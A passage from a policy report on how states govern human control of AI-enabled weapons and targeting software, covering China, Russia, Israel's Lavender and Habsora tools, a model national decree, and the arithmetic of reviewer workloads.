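- *Impossibility of termination*: once started, nobody can stop it.
- *Indiscriminate killing*: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- *Evolution*: it learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond what people expected.

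China suggested a treaty against weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. Such a treaty is more than Russia would accept, but it would ban almost nothing. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that kills regardless of its target has no lawful use. A manufacturer could also exempt any weapon by adding an off switch.

An *acceptable* weapon, by contrast, is always under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. Many weapons would fit neither description. For example, a loitering munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for armoured vehicles without a data link is not unacceptable, because it attacks only certain targets and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper does not explain how states should treat such weapons, although they are the ones armed forces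 are most likely to want.

China argued that a broad ban could damage legitimate defence, because autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily make the whole attack indiscriminate. It gave the example of reconnaissance drones, which may be highly autonomous without choosing anyone to kill. That is a good reason to leave reconnaissance drones out of a ban, but it does not explain why a ban should cover only lethal weapons with all five characteristics.

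China wants countries to choose their own measures for acceptable weapons. China (2025) later repeated its general principles, such as "AI for good" and respect for the law of war. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending an international summit on responsible military AI supported its declaration, but neither China nor the United States signed it, according to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*.

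### The Central Military Commission and the nuclear understanding

The commission could turn China's diplomatic position into orders, and may have done so in secret. None of its published regulations appears to set conditions for human control of AI-enabled weapons. In 2022 it announced general rules on testing military equipment, which presumably cover weapons that use AI. Puranen and Kukkola found that China had not published a strategic document devoted to military AI. China's 2015 and 2019 defence strategies mention the subject only briefly, as part of a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare.

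In early 2025 the Chinese state-owned manufacturer Norinco presented an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company. Outsiders cannot tell which official would have to approve the vehicle for combat, or whether anyone would first have to show that its crew could stop an attack.

China made its most specific commitment in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment did not cover conventional weapons, although Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons.

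The understanding matters because the leaders of two rival nuclear powers endorsed the same principle. But it is a political statement, not a treaty. It names no officials, includes no inspections and does not define human control. Like the launch ban proposed in the US Senate, it allows software to be used in the steps before the final decision.

Within weeks, the US Congress had put a similar principle into statute. No public Chinese instrument appears to do the same. Chinese leaders have strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, since a party that insists on commanding the army is unlikely to let software start a war. These interests make the commitment believable, but they are not evidence that a rule exists.

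### Israel's account of its target approvals

Israel's armed forces have described their internal rules in much more detail. The IDF (2024) published an account of how its analysts use software to find targets, and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It centres on a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which the IDF says binds all its intelligence officers. As the IDF describes it, the process has these steps:

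1. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target. The analyst may use software but must examine the intelligence independently.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal, military and humanitarian factors.
4. For each strike, staff weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. They may not do this for a whole category of targets at once.

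The IDF has named two of the software tools. *Habsora* ("the Gospel") combines data from many sources and suggests buildings or other objects that may have a military use. *Lavender* organises information about people whom the IDF links to armed groups in Gaza. According to the IDF, neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

If this account is accurate, Israel has a binding rule on software that proposes targets, which the American directive mostly lacks. The rule is also more specific than the Australian policy settings, because it requires an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander to act in turn.

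### What journalists reported in 2024

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published a very different account, based on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

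At that speed, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The sources also said the army knew Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time (Fortune, 2024). If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking each target's sex would have caught only the women among them. These figures do not show how many people the army attacked because of Lavender. Fortune said it could not verify the sources' accounts.

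Habsora's pace raised similar concerns. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, says Habsora produces up to 100 targets a day, compared with around 50 a year for human analysts.

The IDF immediately denied the reports. It said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024), and that its orders require analysts to verify targets independently. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, supported this account. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports their view that the tools are only "a very preliminary" stage, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations.

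Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. A press investigation carried by the NZ Herald describes a process close to the official one, in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. But it also reports that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which contradicts the April 2024 denial. In its updated account, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and does not mention a score.

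Other analyses add less new evidence than their number suggests. IEMed (2025), a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies, lists concerns about flawed data and a high tolerance for error, but it relies on the original investigations, as GRIP does. No public inquiry with access to the orders and computer logs appears to have settled the dispute.

The official procedure and the 20-second check may both have been real. An officer who glances at a name and clicks "approve" has formally given human approval. The IDF requires analysts to explore a suggestion "thoroughly", which they can hardly do in 20 seconds, but its public account gives no minimum time. That account, first published in June 2024, describes the regulations "in force", so it cannot show which rules applied in October 2023 or whether a commander had relaxed them.

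Even a careful check may be less independent than it looks. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the IDF aims for a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and the analyst's. A match is strong evidence if the analyst studied the intelligence without knowing Habsora's recommendation. But by the IDF's own description, the analyst sees that recommendation first, and people tend to agree with a machine's answer when they have just seen it.

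### Binding on soldiers, closed to everyone else

The public record answers the seven questions only in part for Russia and Israel. For China's armed forces, it answers none of them.

| Question | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The armed forces, judging by the concept's title | All intelligence officers; other orders bind commanders |
| Which systems are covered? | Weapons that use AI | All tools that help to identify targets |
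| What must be shown about human control? | Not public; the UN submission lists possible methods | That an analyst examined the target independently |
| Who approves? | Not public | An intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander the strike |
| Who may waive or change the rule? | Not public | The procedure changes "as needed"; waivers are not public |
| What is recorded and reported? | Not public | Not public |
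| What follows a breach? | Criminal law punishes war crimes; other penalties are not public | Not public |

The Israeli answers are official claims. The Russian ones combine official claims with inference from a title.

A secret rule can still bind soldiers. An analyst who has read a classified order must obey it, and a superior can check the file and punish a breach. A secret rule can even be stricter than a public one, because its drafters can be more exact. They could set a minimum time for checking each target, or a score below which officers must ignore a name. Publishing these figures would help an enemy evade detection, so in a public document a ministry would probably replace them with a word such as "appropriate".

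Outsiders cannot tell a breach of the rules from an exception. If an officer did approve a target in 20 seconds, the officer may have broken the procedure, which would call for discipline; used a waiver granted by someone more senior, which would call for an inquiry into that official; or followed a rule that allowed quick checks, which would call for a new rule. Without the text of the rules and the record of waivers, nobody outside the army can know which remedy to demand.

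A rule that outsiders cannot read is also easy to weaken. A ministry that deletes a safeguard from a public directive can expect questions from journalists and legislators, but it can delete the same safeguard from a secret order and still truthfully say that its forces follow all current rules.

A promise that secret procedures exist is little help to an ally such as the Australian commander with a partner's targeting tool. Governments can share classified rules with close allies, but only under an agreement that permits it.

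Courts can sometimes examine secret evidence. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs well-founded information before it kills a suspected militant, and must investigate thoroughly and independently afterwards. A judge could use the Intelligence Directorate's procedure to assess whether the army had met that standard. But someone must first bring a case, and the family of a man killed in Gaza is unlikely to know whether software proposed his name.

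The United States also keeps part of its policy secret. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 has a classified annex, and the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have passed the senior review. But the text of Directive 3000.09 is public, and the Pentagon must notify Congress of every waiver. Americans therefore know which questions to ask, and some members of Congress can see at least part of the answers. Neither Russia nor China has a legislature independent enough to oversee the military in this way.

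Secrecy is much easier to justify for some parts of a rule than for others. An enemy who learned which signals make Lavender link a person to an armed group could avoid giving them off. The name of the office that may grant a waiver, or yearly totals of the Pentagon's weapon reviews, would help that enemy little. The IDF has already published its approval steps, apparently without harm to its operations. Russia told the United Nations in 2025 that exchanging information on national measures would strengthen confidence. It could begin by sharing the parts of its concept on who may order an AI weapon into action and who must be able to stop it.

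## What a workable instrument has to contain

Russia, China and Israel publish too little for outsiders to judge their rules, but the five states that publish more also leave gaps. In the table below, "not public" means a classified rule may exist.

| State and main text | Who is bound? | Which systems? | What must be shown about human control? | Who approves? | Who may waive or change it? | What is recorded and reported? | What follows a breach? |
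|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Defense Department staff and forces | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; little decision support | A design that allows appropriate judgment, then a demonstration | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt | Deputy secretary waives the review; the department can rewrite the text | Exemptions on file; approvals and waivers go to Congress | No set penalty |
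| United Kingdom: JSP 936 (2024) | Ministry staff and forces | Almost all AI | Where people are involved and who is responsible | From a delegated official up to a minister, by residual risk | Project teams "tailor"; the ministry can rewrite the text | Yearly internal statement | Halt or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable |
| Australia: policy settings (2026) | Staff of three defence bodies | All AI for defence use | An appropriate control model and trained users | The Accountable Officer accepts the risks | No waiver procedure; the department can update the text | Risks, controls and handovers | None stated |
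| Japan: guideline (2025) | Research and development staff, who "should" follow it | Mainly prototypes with machine learning | A concept that allows judgment, then a design that allows timely intervention | An unnamed ministry body | No waiver procedure; offices apply the text flexibly | Methods, data and algorithms | Cancellation of ineligible projects |
| France: 2019 promise and 2021 ethics opinion | Nobody, under any public rule on autonomous weapons | Lethal weapons with full or partial autonomy | Limits of time and place, as advice only | A service chief decides entry into service, with no public test of control | A minister can drop the promise | No public duty | Criminal law covers war crimes |
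| Russia: 2022 concept | The armed forces, judging by the title | Weapons that use AI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Criminal law covers war crimes |
| China: no public military rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Israel: intelligence procedure, as the army describes it | Intelligence officers | Tools that help to find targets | An analyst examined the target independently | An intelligence officer, then a commander | Changes "as needed"; waivers not public | Not public | Not public |

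### Patterns across the eight states

Most rules whose origins are public began with a promise or a deadline. The Pentagon rewrote its directive as an internal ten-year limit ran out, and must rewrite it again on the president's orders. The British rulebook followed a parliamentary inquiry and a promised date, which the ministry missed by several months. Japan's 2024 policy included a promise of a guideline, which the ministry issued eleven months later. In France, the minister's speech of April 2019 led to an ethics committee, which first met in January 2020, but nobody had promised a rule on weapons and none has appeared in public.

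A strategy can therefore be useful if it names the office that must issue the binding rule and sets a deadline for issuing it. The 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings, encouraged national strategies. The *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), go into much more detail. Their topics include milestones, accountability for implementation, and separate mechanisms for oversight, verification and review. None of their headings concerns waivers, which a ministry will need when the rule becomes difficult to follow.

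The states put their main checks at different stages. Japan reviews a project before research starts, and the United States reviews a weapon before development and again before fielding. Britain and Australia assign duties throughout a system's life, but it is less clear who can refuse the system. Israel's procedure governs use, target by target. A state could combine all of these checks. One that imports most of its weapons would also need a check before it signs a purchase contract. No public text among the eight sets a minimum time for an operator to examine a target.

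Only the American directive names an official who can waive its main review, and Congress has since required notice of each waiver. Elsewhere, flexible wording allows reviews to be skipped without creating the same record. Four of the eight states publish their main rule, but none of them publishes yearly totals of approvals and refusals.

### From one sentence to four documents

Suppose a country with 40,000 troops buys most of its weapons abroad, and its strategy says only that humans remain in control of the use of force. Its government could divide the necessary rules among four documents:

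- a short public *decree* for anything that the ministry should not be able to change quietly;
- a *ministry directive* for reviews, tests and training;
- *rules of engagement* for limits that commanders apply in operations and that an enemy should not see;
- *purchase contracts* for everything that only a supplier can provide.

A country without decrees could use a regulation, or a directive that the minister lays before parliament.

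### Scope, approval and legal review

> *Scope.* This decree covers every weapon that can select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator, and all software that proposes a particular person, object or place for attack. It applies whether the armed forces build, buy or borrow the system, or act on the output of an ally's system.

The decree itself should define which systems it covers, because a ministry that could redefine them could make every other provision meaningless. Like the American definition, the clause classifies a weapon by what it can do. The United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons made the same choice. In a UN transcript of the group's last day in September 2026, the chair says it considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The British government has correctly objected that a capability test also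 covers weapons whose controls never let them act alone. However, a supplier can prove that those controls work, and the approvers can then clear the weapon quickly.

The instrument covers targeting software, as British and Australian practice does. Its last sentence addresses the situation of the Australian commander who has ninety seconds to make a decision using a partner's tool, and whose department's policy does not mention partners' systems.

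> *Approval.* Nobody may start a development project, sign a purchase contract or issue a covered system to troops until the ministry's top civil servant and the chief of defence have both approved that step in writing. Either may refuse, and neither may delegate the decision to anyone who manages the programme.

This also belongs in the decree. The early check comes from Japan, and the use of approvers from different parts of the ministry comes from the United States. The two approvers will be too busy to examine every monthly update, so they should be able to approve a retraining procedure in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass. Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed this for the American directive in 2022. A new type of target would fall outside the approved procedure and go back to them for approval.

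> *Legal review.* Before each approval, a lawyer who does not report to the programme must state in writing whether the armed forces can lawfully use the system and, if so, where and against what. The lawyer must repeat the review after any modification that significantly changes how the system identifies, selects or engages targets, or the expected effects of an attack.

A ministry directive is enough here, since Article 36 already requires every party to Additional Protocol I to carry out a review. The trigger for a new review comes from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft of 18 December 2025. This trigger is more precise than the British reference to a "material" change, and it would cover an update that adds supply trucks to a munition's targets.

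The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes going beyond legal review. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An object that is military only because of its current use can lose that status before the weapon arrives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, then returns to carrying passengers.

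The country could put the ban on targeting people in its decree and the list of permitted objects in its rules of engagement. The restriction to military objects rules out less than it seems to, because it applies only to weapons that select their own targets. A person could still select a civilian truck that is carrying ammunition. The ban on targeting people rules out more, including any future weapon that recognises enemy soldiers better than human soldiers do. But the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger people who are wounded or surrendering. A country that cannot test whether a weapon would avoid that danger has good reason to start with the ban.

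### Testing, operators and records

> *Testing.* An office outside the programme must test each covered system with operators from the unit that will receive it, at the pace and in the conditions the unit expects. The test must include wrong targets. The office must tell the approvers how many wrong targets and how many correct targets the operators rejected.

The testing method belongs in a directive, and the pass marks can go in a classified annex. The ICRC wants any treaty to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that buyers must be able to test suppliers' claims independently. One secretary's order cut most of the American test office's authorised civilian posts, so the decree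 should at least establish the test office and its right to report directly to the officials who grant approval.

A country of this size may not be able to afford a full test range. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest standard certification for the safety and reliability of military AI, modelled on existing specifications for software and cybersecurity. Allies that used the same standard could accept some of each other's results, but each would still have to test its own operators.

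> *Operators.* An operator may reject a proposed target, or stop an attack where the weapon allows it, without permission and without giving a reason at the time. Nobody may penalise an operator who does so in good faith. Only people who have passed a test on the current version of the system may approve its targets.

An operator's authority to reject what software proposes belongs in the rules of engagement, which troops use during a mission. The French ethics committee supports this right. The training requirement belongs in a directive, and the American services must certify their operators' training. For a munition that nobody can recall, the limits have to be set before launch. The UN draft lists four limits a commander could set: types of target, duration, area, and the number of attacks the weapon may make on its own.

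> *Records.* The system must log every proposal with the time, the software version, the data behind it, what the operator opened, and what the operator decided. The ministry must keep the logs for ten years and give investigators access to them.

The supplier has to build the logging function, so the contract should require it, and a directive should set how long the logs are kept. Persi Paoli and Afina note that armed forces already use logbooks and after-action reviews. The US Senate committee's 2026 bill would require similar records of target selection and operators' actions. In Israel, an investigator could use such logs to determine whether officers really approved targets in 20 seconds.

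> *Incidents.* Anyone who sees a covered system strike, or nearly strike, a wrong target must tell the inspector general within 24 hours. The inspector general may suspend the system. An official who issues a system without approval, or a commander who uses a suspended one, commits a disciplinary offence.

This provision can go in a directive if the country's military discipline law allows a directive to create the named offences. The contract should give the supplier a matching duty to report faults. The UN draft requires effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law of war. The inclusion of near misses comes from the Senate bill. The named offences establish how breaches are handled, which the public texts mostly leave to ordinary discipline.

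### Waivers, parliament and amendment

> *Waivers.* Only the minister may waive a requirement. A waiver must be in writing, apply to one system in one operation, and last no more than 90 days. The minister may not waive the legal review or an operator's authority to reject a target.

> *Reports.* Every March the minister must publish how many systems the approvers accepted and refused, and how many waivers and incidents there were. The minister must tell parliament's defence committee about each waiver within 30 days, in closed session if necessary.

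The decree should contain both provisions. The American directive is a precedent for giving the power to one named official, though it lacks the time limit and the protection for legal checks. British-style tailoring by project teams is quicker but leaves a committee less to examine. The 30-day notice copies the duty Congress imposed on the Pentagon. If a yearly total of one would identify a secret programme, the minister could give the figure only to the committee.

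> *Changes.* The government may change this decree only by publishing a new one, with reasons, at least 30 days before it takes effect. The ministry must review the technical annexes every year and the decree every five years. The decree stays in force until a new one replaces it.

The ten-year limit on the first American directive shows that a fixed review date can force an update, and the overdue 2026 revision shows why the old text should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Annual review should cover only the annexes, so that the basic rules don't change every year during a four-year weapons project. The 30-day notice gives limited protection because a government that created it by decree can remove it the same way, though it would have to do so publicly. A parliament that wants more protection can put the provision in a statute.

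### What the contract has to specify

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that a ministry write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before it invites bids. "The operator must remain in control" meets none of these criteria. A usable requirement might be that the screen shows the original image within two seconds, or that the system never treats an unanswered proposal as approved. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. For imported software, it should also require the supplier to give notice of each update, provide test results for the new version, and let the ministry keep using the old version while it checks those results.

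They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. This would especially help small buyers. A company may decline to redesign its product for one order of a few dozen systems, but it has more reason to redesign it if several countries publish the same requirements. Governments would have to keep some operational thresholds secret, but could give them to companies during the bidding.

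### Sixty proposed targets an hour

Suppose, for illustration, that the country buys software that examines drone video and proposes 60 targets an hour. If one reviewer checks them all before an officer decides whether to strike, the reviewer has at most one minute for each.

Suppose the rules of engagement require at least five minutes of review for each proposal, and a unit receives sixty proposals an hour. That is 300 minutes of review every hour, which would fully occupy five people. If breaks, handovers and questions leave each reviewer 45 useful minutes an hour, the unit needs seven reviewers on duty (300 ÷ 45 = 6.7). Covering the full day in eight-hour shifts takes 21 people, not counting cover for leave and illness.

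If the unit keeps one reviewer, the pace has to fall to at most 12 proposals an hour. The other 48 each hour join a queue, which would reach 384 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Most of those vehicles would have moved by then, so the rules should make old proposals lapse. The system should never approve them automatically because nobody had time to review them.

More reviewers can also move the bottleneck to the officer who orders the strikes. If six of the 60 proposals are wrong and the reviewers stop five of them, the officer still receives 55 an hour and has about 65 seconds to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The minimum time therefore has to apply to everyone whose judgment the law requires, including that officer.

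Even five minutes may achieve little if the reviewer sees only the software's summary and a confidence score, and has nothing else to examine in the extra four minutes. A tired reviewer can wait for the clock to run out and click "approve". People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which researchers call *automation bias*. The UN draft asks states to reduce this bias "as much as possible". One way is to show the reviewer the raw video and record what they see in it before the software's label appears. The reviewer also needs a second source, such as a radio intercept or a recent report from troops nearby, and a commander who does not treat a high rejection rate as poor work.

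The approvers therefore need to know how many errors the reviewers catch, as well as how long each review takes. If the reviewers catch only half of the six wrong proposals each hour, three get through, or 72 a day. Testers can measure the catch rate by planting wrong targets in an exercise. Assuming that each error is an independent trial, the reviewers would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors for testers to be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty, because 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the test takes 600 proposals, or 50 hours of review at five minutes each. A mid-sized army can run this test before it fields the software, but probably not after every monthly update, when it would have to settle for a shorter test of the changed functions.

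A single minimum review time would be wrong for some uses. A ship's crew cannot spend five minutes deciding whether to shoot down an incoming missile, and the missile has no civilians aboard. The directive should require a minimum for each type of mission, and the rules of engagement should contain the figures.

### What the United Nations decision could require

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told the expert group to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. The 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). After the drafting is done, they will decide whether the instrument is binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new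 rules within two years* (2026). The chair-designate of the responsible committee had proposed fifteen days of negotiation a year and a "draft protocol" by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The decision does not yet require any state to change its law, and a non-binding text would not do so either. A protocol would bind the states that joined it, and many of them would need new national rules to carry it out.

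An instrument's content is easier to predict than its legal form. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The draft from December 2025 shows what the group's members had provisionally accepted by that month. It called for legal reviews, realistic tests, training, limits on each operation, and a way to deactivate a weapon or make it self-destruct. A ministry could do most of this by directive. But the draft also required states to suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction, and to refrain from manufacturing or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Those duties would involve regulating private companies, so many countries would need criminal and export-control statutes.

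The draft changed before the group adopted it. In the United Nations' transcript of a September preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" after last-minute demands from a few delegations. The ICRC had already objected in August that the text no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

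States also disagree about what they accepted. On the group's last day, Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, declared that "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. Russia wants states to choose their own forms and methods of control. If these views prevail, even a binding protocol would add little for a state that already reviews its weapons properly.

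The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it may cover weapons that the United States classes as semi-autonomous because troops are not meant to use their autonomous mode. The chair also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks objects from a general class counts as autonomous. However, the group called the definition a working characterisation, and the December draft allowed for later changes and exclusions.

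The expert group deals with autonomous weapons, so a protocol may not cover software that proposes 60 targets an hour to a person. The December draft also did not require named approvers, a waiver procedure or reports to a parliament. A country that waits for the United Nations before writing those rules could still be without them in 2029. It would do better to issue its decree now and require a review of it within six months of any international text.

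### Do binding rules slow forces down?

A reviewer who must spend at least five minutes on each proposed target can handle at most 12 an hour instead of 60, and some real targets will escape during the delay. An enemy without such a rule may strike first. A government that adopts the minimum should tell its commanders plainly about these risks and provide the extra reviewers, because a unit without them will be tempted to ignore the rule.

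However, the number of approvals an hour is a poor measure of military success. In the example, 72 wrong targets a day could mean 72 wasted munitions, some dead civilians and perhaps dead friendly troops. Time spent catching those errors has military value too.

Clear rules can save time before a weapon reaches troops. Some American officers mistook the directive for a ban, and under the 2012 version, services that wanted approval did not know where to apply. Goussac and Boulanin argue that suppliers who know the requirements from the start can avoid expensive redesign, and that ministries can spend less time asking for missing documents. They also warn against assuming that states must choose between speed and responsibility. Their evidence, from documents, interviews and a workshop, supports their explanation of how clear requirements produce savings better than it supports any particular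 saving, because they found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they buy AI quickly.

Approvals can still become a bottleneck if two officials are slow to decide. The directive could give them 30 days to decide on an ordinary system and 72 hours on an urgent one, and require them to explain any missed deadline to the minister in writing. A missed deadline should not count as approval. Goussac and Boulanin report that the F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from concept to first delivery. A month's review adds little to the schedule of a large weapon like that, but it is a real delay for software that changes every few weeks. The approvers can avoid much of that delay by agreeing on the retraining procedure and its tests before the first version reaches the troops.
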